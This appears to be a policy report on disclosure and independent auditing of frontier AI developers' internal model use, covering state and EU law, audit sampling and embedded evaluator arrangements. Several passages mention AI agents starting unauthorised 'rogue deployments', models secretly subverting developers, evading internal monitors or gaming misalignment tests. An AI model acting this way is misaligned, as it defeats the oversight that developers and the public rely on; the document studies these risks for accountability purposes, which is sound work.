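Anthropic's reports go further than the law requires. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both the alert and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026), a copy of the code checked in October, give 1 January 2027 as the date the act takes effect. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which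 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has refused to sign.

Both state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but their heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Law | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Publicity | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Intended uses and restrictions. Large developers add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. | The public | Public, with redactions | Not covered |
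| SB 53 | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Confidential | Covered, if an assessment exists |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident: 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Date, description, why it qualifies, and whether internal use was involved | The same office, or a suitable authority in urgent cases | Confidential, with anonymised yearly totals from 2027 | Covered |
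| RAISE Act | Release, as in California | As in California | The public | Public, with redactions | Not covered |
| RAISE Act | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the state agrees to | As in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Confidential, though the office may share it with other agencies | Covered, if an assessment exists |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident: 72 hours, or 24 in urgent cases | As in California | The same New York office, and a suitable authority in urgent cases | Confidential, with a yearly report from 2028 | Covered |
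| EU AI Act | Training passes 10²⁵ operations, or the developer learns that it will: two weeks | Notice that the model has reached this size | European Commission | The Commission publishes a list of such models | Only models meant for the EU market |
| EU Code of Practice | Before a model goes on the market, after material changes in risk, and generally every six months for the most capable models | A Model Report on risks, safeguards and uses, including use in building or checking other models | The EU's AI Office | A public summary where it is needed to assess or reduce risk | Partly covered |
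| EU AI Act and Code | Serious incident: 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | What happened and how the developer responded | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Confidential | Partly covered |

Of the three, only European law requires a developer to notify anyone because of the size of a training run. But the Act applies to models placed on the EU market. Its preamble excludes a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that a research model used only by its staff fits this description. The AI Office could answer that a model which writes the code for the next product is essential to that product. Once a model is on the market, its Model Report must describe how the developer uses the model to build, oversee or evaluate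 other models.

In the two American laws, the only regular report on internal use is the summary sent every three months. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish their risk assessments of models for internal use, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Legislators removed this requirement and made the summaries confidential.

The duty also resembles the badly designed one that Arnold and Llerena describe. A developer must send a summary of "any assessment" it has made, so a developer that has made none has nothing to send. The duty to follow a published framework narrows this gap, because the framework must describe how a large developer assesses the risks of internal use. If the developer promises quarterly assessments in its framework, skipping one is a breach. If it promises assessments "as appropriate", it can go a year without one and arguably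 comply with both duties.

In California, a developer can also choose a different schedule by writing to the Office of Emergency Services. The schedule must be reasonable, but the office does not have to approve it. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires New York's office to agree to the change.

A legislature could close most of the gap by requiring a report even when there is no assessment to summarise. The report could be two sentences long: "We made no assessment of internal use between 1 April and 30 June. The last one dates from 12 January, and the next is due on 15 August." The developer would then have to state in writing that it had made no assessment, and a false statement would itself be a violation.

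*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while government bodies verify their claims. For internal use, the public can't see whether the companies or the government bodies are doing their part. California's yearly report will cover critical safety incidents but not the summaries, so it doesn't have to show how many developers sent one. New York's office may add any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could list which developers filed and when, without revealing the contents.

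### What to disclose about internal deployment

Neither state specifies what a summary should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) offers a list of questions in four categories. It covers any model that does sensitive work inside a developer, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. Publicly available models are included because they can do just as much damage from inside the company as unreleased ones.

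On capabilities, a developer would explain how its internal models relate to its public ones and where they are much stronger, for example at hacking. It would report the internal models' scores on a few public tests of research and coding skill, and what share of the computing power it uses to run models internally goes to them. A rising share would suggest that AI is doing more of the research. Publishing the share could also alarm competitors into speeding up, so Charnock and colleagues would let a developer publish a rough figure, or give the figure only to a regulator or a reviewer bound to secrecy.

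The questions about usage are which tasks the models do, how long they work without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. The last may be the most useful number on the list, because it can fall from 90% to 40% over a year without anyone deciding that people should stop checking.

For safety measures, the developer would describe its monitoring and controls, explain how it has tried to defeat them, and publish the models' scores on tests for misalignment. Charnock and colleagues give an example of why outsiders should see some of this. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

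The governance questions cover which uses the company forbids, who has access, which worrying behaviours it monitors for and how it plans to respond to them, and how often it reviews its rules. Some of this is already public. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that it set aside 24 hours to test Claude Mythos Preview for misalignment before deploying it widely inside the company.

Charnock and colleagues suggest four items to start with for a developer that finds the full list too much: the behaviours it monitors and its planned responses, the capability gap between its internal and public models, the safeguards, and the share of pipeline changes that people review. They want a report after any significant change in internal use, or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Reporting after significant changes avoids much of the delay of a purely periodic system, although the developer still judges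 which changes are significant. If little has changed, the quarterly report can be short and mostly reaffirm the last one.

The list describes a company's current state better than its decisions. A reader would learn that a model works unattended for hours, but not who approved this or when. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal deployments were active at one time and how long each had lasted, but gave these questions a lower priority than they deserve for accountability. If a developer reports nine internal deployments in March and seven in June, readers can ask what happened to the other two. They can't make this comparison with a general description of safeguards. A developer could add, in a few lines, each deployment's start date, approver and most recent safety test date.

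### A record for a model that stays inside

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release but still published its benchmark results and reported a large increase in its hacking ability. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers how the model was being used, how Anthropic had monitored its training, and how well the model could keep secrets or reason in ways people cannot follow. So a company can document a withheld model in almost as much detail as a released one.

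Outsiders know less about Model 2, one of the two unreleased models in the August report. Anthropic has no current plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and scores about 1.5 points higher on Anthropic's capability index, with wide error bars. The company has not run its full set of pre-release tests on it. Anthropic also said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

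A company that withholds a model should start its record by disclosing that the model exists, when training ended and when staff began using it. The record should also compare the model with the best one the public can use, and list the tests that staff ran and those they skipped. The skipped tests matter because a company may leave out some safety testing when no launch is coming, even though its staff and systems are exposed to the model every day.

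The record should also name who decided to withhold the model and why. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 may be too specialised to sell, too dangerous to release, or too likely to help competitors catch up. These reasons have different implications. If the model is too dangerous for customers, for example, outsiders will want to know what makes it safe enough for employees.

Finally, the record should cover when someone will revisit the decision and what the model does inside the company, including whether the company trains other models on its output. A company that retires the model should also record whether it kept the weights, since someone could still steal them.

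### What happened when medicine registered its trials

Medical researchers had a similar problem with studies that nobody published. Erick Turner and colleagues measured it in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008). They could count the unpublished trials because drug companies must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about the trials they will rely on for approval, whatever the results. Of 74 antidepressant trials, the FDA judged 38 positive, and companies published all but one of those. Of the other 36, they left 22 unpublished and published 11 in a way that made the result look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA had judged only 51% positive.

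Public registries give everyone the kind of list that Turner and colleagues got from the FDA. The US government opened one, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, and in 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered at the start. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015) covers large American trials of heart disease treatments. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

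Registration probably explains part of this fall, because researchers who have declared their main outcome can't easily replace it with one that turned out better. About half of the later trials found a benefit on some other outcome, which researchers might once have presented as the main result. But Kaplan and Irvin compared two periods rather than running an experiment, and ordinary treatment for heart disease improved over those decades, which made it harder for any new treatment to show a further benefit. The sample is also small, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

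Registries have been less successful at getting results out on time. A 2007 US law requires many trials to post their results within a year of completion. Monique Anderson and colleagues, in *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (2015), checked about 13,000 trials that were probably subject to the law. Only 13% had reported within the year, and 38% had reported by the end of the study. After the government clarified the rules in 2017, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre examined 4,209 trials in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020). They found that 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that reporting improved, though more than a third of results were still missing. The FDA did not issue its first formal notice of noncompliance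 until April 2021.

An AI developer's overdue report would be harder to spot than a clinical trial's. Clinical trials are on a public list, so DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre could work out which results were late and who owed them. Nobody outside the Office of Emergency Services can check California's summaries of internal use in the same way.

The journals had leverage because researchers wanted to publish. AI developers want to launch products, so a law could require a company to update its list of unreleased models before each release. This would not affect a developer that never released anything, but it would give the others a reason to finish a report that nobody inside the company is waiting for.

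### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information private. A detailed account of an internal monitoring system could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. Figures on computing power could reveal a training run long before the product appears. Charnock and colleagues also worry that a company might cite its competitors' weaker practices as a reason not to improve its own.

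Disclosure may also discourage a company from looking for problems, as Arnold and Llerena warned. If Anthropic had not gone back through its contractors' transcripts, it would have had less to disclose in August. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so Anthropic may look more careless than its rivals.

Charnock and colleagues address most of these concerns with tiered disclosure, in which the public gets a general report and regulators and trusted reviewers get the sensitive details through secure channels. A developer could also delay a disclosure, for example by telling auditors immediately which family an internal model belongs to and telling the public later. Similarly, in clinical trial registries, a company seeking approval for a new drug can ask to delay posting its results, but the entry showing that the trial exists is normally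 public from the start.

Tiered disclosure works well for security and competition, provided somebody trustworthy reads the private version. Anthropic (2025) showed METR all the text redacted from its pilot risk report and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR also saw non-public material when it reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Someone who had read only the public version would have had trouble making that criticism with the same authority.

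The arrangement was weaker in August. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review and did not. The company instead gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages and documents and had it check the draft. The model's review, which Anthropic published, criticised the company for completely redacting an incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave, and argued that it could have published a more abstract account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair, but the incident stayed secret. The company deserves some credit for publishing the criticisms, but a review by a developer's own model does not replace an independent one.

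Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and must keep the full text for five years. The law does not require anyone outside the company to check the explanation. An earlier draft would have required outside audits for some systems, but legislators dropped that requirement before passing the bill (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). A bill introduced in the New York State Senate in May 2026 would require an outside verifier to read the unredacted documents every year and report whether the redactions were justified.

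Tiered disclosure does less about the incentive not to look for failures, because bad news that goes only to a regulator is still bad news for the company. Confidentiality may even strengthen that incentive, since a company that has looked hard can't get public credit for it. A minimum list of required tests would also help here. Each public report could give the date and scope of the company's last search for safeguard failures, so that a developer with nothing to disclose would have to show how much it had searched, whether 133 million exchanges or none.

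## Auditing for decisions that were never recorded

The chain of hashes in a well-built decision register reveals when someone has altered an entry, but not when a manager has never filed one or when a company has left an awkward episode out of its quarterly report. Financial auditors have looked for missing records for well over a century, and much of their method would work at an AI developer.

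### Vouching and tracing

An auditor checking a factory's record of what it owes its suppliers can pick 50 entries from the ledger and ask for the invoice and delivery note behind each one. Accountants call this vouching, and it tests whether the recorded items are true. It can expose a purchase that never happened, but it can't find a bill that the bookkeeper left in a drawer, because the auditor chooses only from bills already in the ledger.

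To find that bill, the auditor has to work in the other direction, starting with delivery notes from the warehouse, or payments from the first weeks of the new year, and looking for the matching entries in the ledger. Accountants call this tracing, and it tests whether the record is complete.

Companies usually want to look financially stronger than they are, so auditors worry more about invented assets and unrecorded debts. Awkward safety decisions are more like debts, because a developer's staff have little reason to invent a decision to override a warning but may have good reason to leave one out of the record.

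An auditor should start from a list supplied by someone with no interest in shortening it. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. The Financial Times reported that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had gone more than three years without asking a Singapore bank directly about accounts supposedly held there, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. That was a failure of vouching, but tracing would fail in the same way if the company had edited the list.

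### From computing jobs back to the register

Staff at an AI developer can avoid writing a decision down, but they can rarely carry it out without using a system that keeps its own log. For example, they have to book computers to train a model and change an agent's permissions to give it new powers.

| Trace | Where the auditor gets it | Decisions it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Computing jobs | The scheduling software, checked against the cloud provider's bills | Starting or extending a training run, repeating a test until the result improves |
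| Access grants | The system that manages accounts | Using an unreleased model internally, giving an agent wider permissions |
| Changes to code and settings | The archive of past versions | Switching off a monitor, altering a test but keeping its name |
| Alerts | The monitoring system | Letting an activity continue after a warning |
| Contracts and payments | The accounts department | Hiring people to rate a model's answers, cancelling an outside test |

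An auditor with a list of alerts would have found the decision by OpenAI's on-call staff to let the hacking tests continue after 27 June. Access grants might have led an auditor to the platforms where Anthropic's contractors worked without the biological safeguards, because the auditor could have asked who approved the contractors' access and on what terms.

With invented numbers, a test of one quarter's computing jobs might go like this:

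1. The auditor asks the engineers who run the computers, and not the research managers, for a list of every job from April to June. It contains 40,000 jobs.
2. The auditor compares the list with the bill. The jobs add up to 49 million chip-hours, but the company paid for 52 million, so the auditor asks about the other 3 million before going further.
3. The auditor draws jobs at random and tells nobody beforehand which ones.
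4. For each job, the auditor looks for a register entry that the company locked before the job started, and reads it to see whether it covers what the job did. Routine work passes if a written rule covers it.
5. Where nothing matches, the auditor asks whoever ran the job who approved it.

Software could compare all 40,000 jobs with the register in seconds, especially if nobody can start a job without an entry number. A person still has to read some of the jobs, because a manager could file one entry called "routine research" and attach 5,000 jobs to it.

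The postponed sabotage test is a harder case, because a test that nobody ran creates no job. The auditor starts from the tests the company has promised and looks for the job each should have produced. The log would show a sabotage test in January and none by mid-April. Since no entry explains the gap, the auditor would know to ask the manager about it.

### How many jobs to check

If a share p of the jobs has no entry, a single random check has a 1 − p chance of landing on a job that does. The chance that n checks all land on such jobs, so that the auditor finds nothing wrong, is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one gap, the auditor needs

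(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

If 5% of jobs lack an entry, an auditor needs to check 59 jobs chosen at random to have at least a 95% chance of finding one without an entry. The chance of missing them all is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048. With 58 checks, it is about 0.051.

| Share of jobs without an entry | Checks needed to find at least one, with 95% probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
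| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The sample size needed is roughly three divided by the share. The total number of jobs barely matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a company with ten times as many jobs needs a sample of about the same size.

If 5% or more of the jobs lacked entries in the register, an auditor who checked 59 jobs would find an entry for every one less than one time in twenty. Such a result does not show that the register is 95% likely to be complete. A company with 1,600 unrecorded jobs out of 40,000, or 4%, would still pass about one time in eleven. If the auditor finds 2 gaps in 59 jobs, the best estimate of the share without entries is about 3%, but the true share could plausibly be as high as 10%.

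Random checks are good at finding sloppiness but would probably miss a single hidden job. If staff hid one job out of 40,000, 299 checks would have less than a 1% chance of finding it. Financial auditors have the same problem with one large hidden transaction among thousands of small ones. They deal with it partly by sampling individual dollars, which makes a $1 million invoice a thousand times as likely to be picked as a $1,000 invoice. An auditor of AI developers could sample chip-hours in the same way. A secret training run that used 5% of the quarter's computing would then have a 95% chance of appearing among 59 checks, even if it were a single job.

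That does not catch decisions that involve little computing but have large consequences, such as switching off a monitor, which may take one line of code. The auditor should list such settings in advance and check every change to them, which is feasible because there should be few.

### Decisions that leave no trace

Sampling records can't reveal a test that nobody thought of. If nobody at a company considered whether a model could pass hidden instructions to its successor, there will be no job, alert or email about it, and no promise to test for it. This is a nondecision in Bachrach and Baratz's sense, and an auditor can find it only by comparing the company's log with other developers' tests or a regulator's minimum list. That comparison will still miss a danger that the whole industry has overlooked.

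Auditors also have no traces to follow when people settle something aloud and carry on as before, or when they do the work on machines the auditors don't know about. The comparison with the cloud bill helps with rented machines but less with a cluster the company owns, though a sizeable cluster uses a lot of electricity and somebody pays that bill.

To find the rest, the auditor has to talk to people. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says of a company's employees, "They tell you what you're missing." An engineer may mention over lunch that the team used to run a certain test and stopped. Whether an outside auditor can have such conversations depends on the terms of access.

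### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can support. At higher levels, auditors see more for themselves and rely less on what the company tells them.

| Level | Access | What the auditor can conclude | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Mainly how one particular system behaves | The best existing practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
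| AAL-2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in a single system | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Broader and deeper again, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Stronger conclusions about the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to check even for deliberate concealment | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

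Most outside testing at that time was at or below the first level. Evaluators typically received a nearly finished model through an interface and experimented with it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which began much earlier in development. It also could not have shown who decided to let the agents keep running.

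A completeness test needs something like AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see material that includes the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff, which is roughly the evidence the test requires. But an AAL-2 auditor still assumes that the list of jobs is genuine. Ruling out a forged list or a hidden cluster would require AAL-4, which nobody yet knows how to reach at reasonable cost. For now, a completeness test can catch a company that is careless or mildly evasive, but it will probably miss an organised deception.

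The levels also go out of date within a single audit, since a conclusion can become misleading days after the auditor reaches it. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each finding and withdraw it automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For example, a finding that the register was complete in June might lapse when the company moves its research to a new cluster.

### METR's pilot and the silent exit

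Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, the evaluator METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them hard to shut down.

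Because the pilot was not tied to a release, it could examine internal models that no launch would have exposed to review. The companies also had no right to approve the public report, though some had held that right under earlier arrangements. But METR said the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It made substantial concessions to the companies and was unusually frank about them. Companies could redact or anonymise their non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

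METR's most damaging concession was to let companies leave without announcing their departure. A company could withdraw for any reason until it approved the use of its information. Readers of the report see four companies but can't tell whether a fifth joined and then left because it disliked what METR was finding. The same problem arises when a company tests 27 versions of a model and publishes only one score. Publishing a list at the start could fix both problems, and in METR's case this would mean naming the participants on the first day. Some companies might then refuse to join, which is presumably why METR allowed unannounced exits in a pilot with no precedent.

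### Anthropic's terms of October 2026

The next arrangement went further by giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that this access had begun. Сизов (2026) reports in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the six METR staff have company laptops, desks and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic has encouraged employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

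Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

This was a real change from the terms of a few months earlier. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it. They saw only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers have to trust that the veto didn't make them more cautious while they were writing.

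The October terms apply to only some of Anthropic's evaluators. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish. An outsider judging the value of a particular review therefore has to find out which terms governed it.

### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's four agreements

On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive had promised to take in evaluators, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI as well. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

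Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has the largest of the four pilots whose staffing is public. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months on training, testing and internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and may set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar faults. Goodfire, which runs the fourth pilot, studies what happens inside models, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks a lot like contract work.

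| | METR's pilot, early 2026 | METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 | Transluce at OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal models and answers to questions | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, records and pre-approved staff | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI rules on requests for more |
| Subject | Rogue deployments | Risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about models working against OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests |
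| Length | One month | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Publication | Companies could not block the report | No veto | Two reports | One report, with nothing on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Any non-public information | Narrow categories, and METR may comment | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

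Transluce has published the fullest terms for embedded assessment. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member, screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI declined, revealing decisions that outsiders would otherwise never hear about. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

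Under one clause, Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them. But the public will learn nothing from this assessment about those internal models, which are the ones it has the fewest other ways to learn about.

Von Arx also complains, according to NPR, that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm. These rules give an engineer reason to hesitate before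 telling Apollo about a test that was quietly stopped.

OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The four evaluators are credible, and no law required OpenAI to invite them. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for both but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which asks for much less, and did not mention the 12 September pledge. Altman had set no date, so OpenAI can still say that employee-like access is coming.

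*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes a better default for access, under which evaluators would get whatever they ask for unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. It also recommends continuous assessment and a detailed public report at least every quarter, and discusses unannounced visits by evaluators as an option. Such visits would help test whether the register is complete, since a company that knows the date of the audit can fill in its register the week before, although the locked timestamps would reveal some of this.

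### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The White House accord gives companies until 31 December 2026 to hire an external auditor, and Illinois's SB 315, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, requires large developers to hire one every year. In both cases the company picks the auditor, and the best evidence on whether that choice matters comes from factories in India.

The state of Gujarat required polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They left about half of 473 plants under the old rules. For the others, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams remeasured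 the same pollutants at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched these checks.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust from smokestacks. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors had been writing down readings just below the limit, and some had probably not measured anything. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. This improvement held when the researchers compared the same auditors' work under both sets of rules, so it was not just a result of the new rules attracting more honest people. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest sites.

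The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment rather than the fee or the repeat checks. It also depended on there being a correct answer, which a second team could check by measuring the dust again. But two careful evaluators may disagree about whether a model is deceptive. Completeness tests are closer to the Gujarat case, because a second auditor can draw another 59 jobs and see whether a similar share of entries is missing.

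Randomly assigning auditors would be difficult in AI. Gujarat had plenty of auditors, but only a few organisations can assess a frontier developer, and several of these have already worked with most of the companies. A central fund and repeat checks would be easier to arrange. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal.

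Non-profit evaluators still depend on AI companies for access, even when the companies don't pay them. METR lives on donations, and had not taken payment from AI companies for evaluations when its founder, Beth Barnes, posted about its funding under the name elizabethbarnes. Transluce is not charging OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. But an evaluator that loses access has nothing to evaluate, and METR acknowledges that the need for good working relationships affected its pilot, including how hard it fought over redactions.

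Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that financial auditors with such ties would often have to withdraw. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's money, but since late 2025 it has partnered with Anthropic to sell Anthropic's models to businesses. Banning every tie would leave hardly anyone qualified, so disclosure and waiting periods between jobs are probably the most that can work for now.

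### A power to stop

Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that an evaluator with a desk, a laptop and even the right to publish still lacks a bank supervisor's independent pay, route for escalating concerns and power to act. Their test is "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension".

By that test, METR is not a supervisor. The post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Gyges wrote in September that METR had no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic could not revoke. The October terms removed the veto over publication but gave METR no power over what Anthropic trains or uses.

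Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that all the participating laboratories would have to pay into one fund, from which an independent body would pay the evaluators. A concern would go first to a named senior person in the company, then to the board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. At the end, someone who does not report to the chief executive could halt any action on a short published list: starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set capability, or letting agents work outside a sealed test environment. A contract could create all this without a new law, though Rosenbacke and colleagues think it would take a law to make it last.

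A company could adopt a half-measure, such as renaming its evaluator a supervisor and changing nothing else, or writing the list of actions so that it never applies. The American aviation regulator let Boeing check much of its own work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes of the plane later killed 346 people.

Few companies would sign such a contract while their rivals were not bound by one. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this, and for now ask only that companies publish who holds each power. They give less attention to the risk that employees may talk less freely to somebody who can halt their project. In American aviation, NASA collects pilots' confidential reports and a separate regulator issues penalties. The AI industry could do the same by giving the power to halt projects to a separate body that reads the embedded evaluators' reports, rather than to the evaluators themselves. The escalation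 clauses in Transluce's agreement slightly resemble this arrangement, but the committee at the top belongs to OpenAI's own foundation.

The power could also be much narrower than a general right to halt development. A contract might bar the company from starting any new run above a certain size if more than 5% of the large computing jobs in an auditor's sample have no register entry. The bar would lift once a second sample came out clean. The auditor would not have to judge whether any model was dangerous. Managers would have a strong reason to make sure the entries were written, and a company that keeps good records would lose nothing.

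### Whether the claims are precise enough to audit

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, raises a more basic doubt about auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of their models are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Because the science is young, outsiders can hardly tell whether a model that scores well on misalignment tests has become safer or has been trained to do well on those tests. An auditor who certifies a vague claim makes it seem better supported than it is.

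Cotra thinks that far more evidence first needs to be published, in enough detail for outside scientists to form their own opinions. Companies would learn from one another's methods, which they seldom share privately. Readers could also judge the evaluators, and a company would gain less by choosing a friendly one. Cotra concedes that METR has not fully met this standard, since the Hugging Face report left out the prompts and code behind its analysis.

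Developers and evaluators have started to respond by making safety claims more specific. OpenAI published principles for outside assessors in September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that they define a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, stated with its conditions and limits. A safety case is a structured argument built from such claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising each assessment around verifying or falsifying these claims.

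Apollo's pilot suggests how much this approach can establish. One of its four claims is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. That claim is precise enough to audit because a single clear example would refute it, although a search that finds nothing would leave some doubt. Another claim is that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. To test it, an assessor has to imagine subversion that is hard to detect, and failing to imagine it proves little. Cotra's objection seems right about claims of this second kind, which matter most if models become much more capable.

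It applies less to claims about what people did. Finding out whether someone approved a model's use on 9 April doesn't require settling an open scientific question, such as whether the model would deceive its developer. An auditor can trace 59 jobs to the register, find four with no entry and publish that number this year, using methods that accountants already use. The number would also help with the evidence that Cotra wants, because scientists need to know whether they are seeing all of a company's test results.

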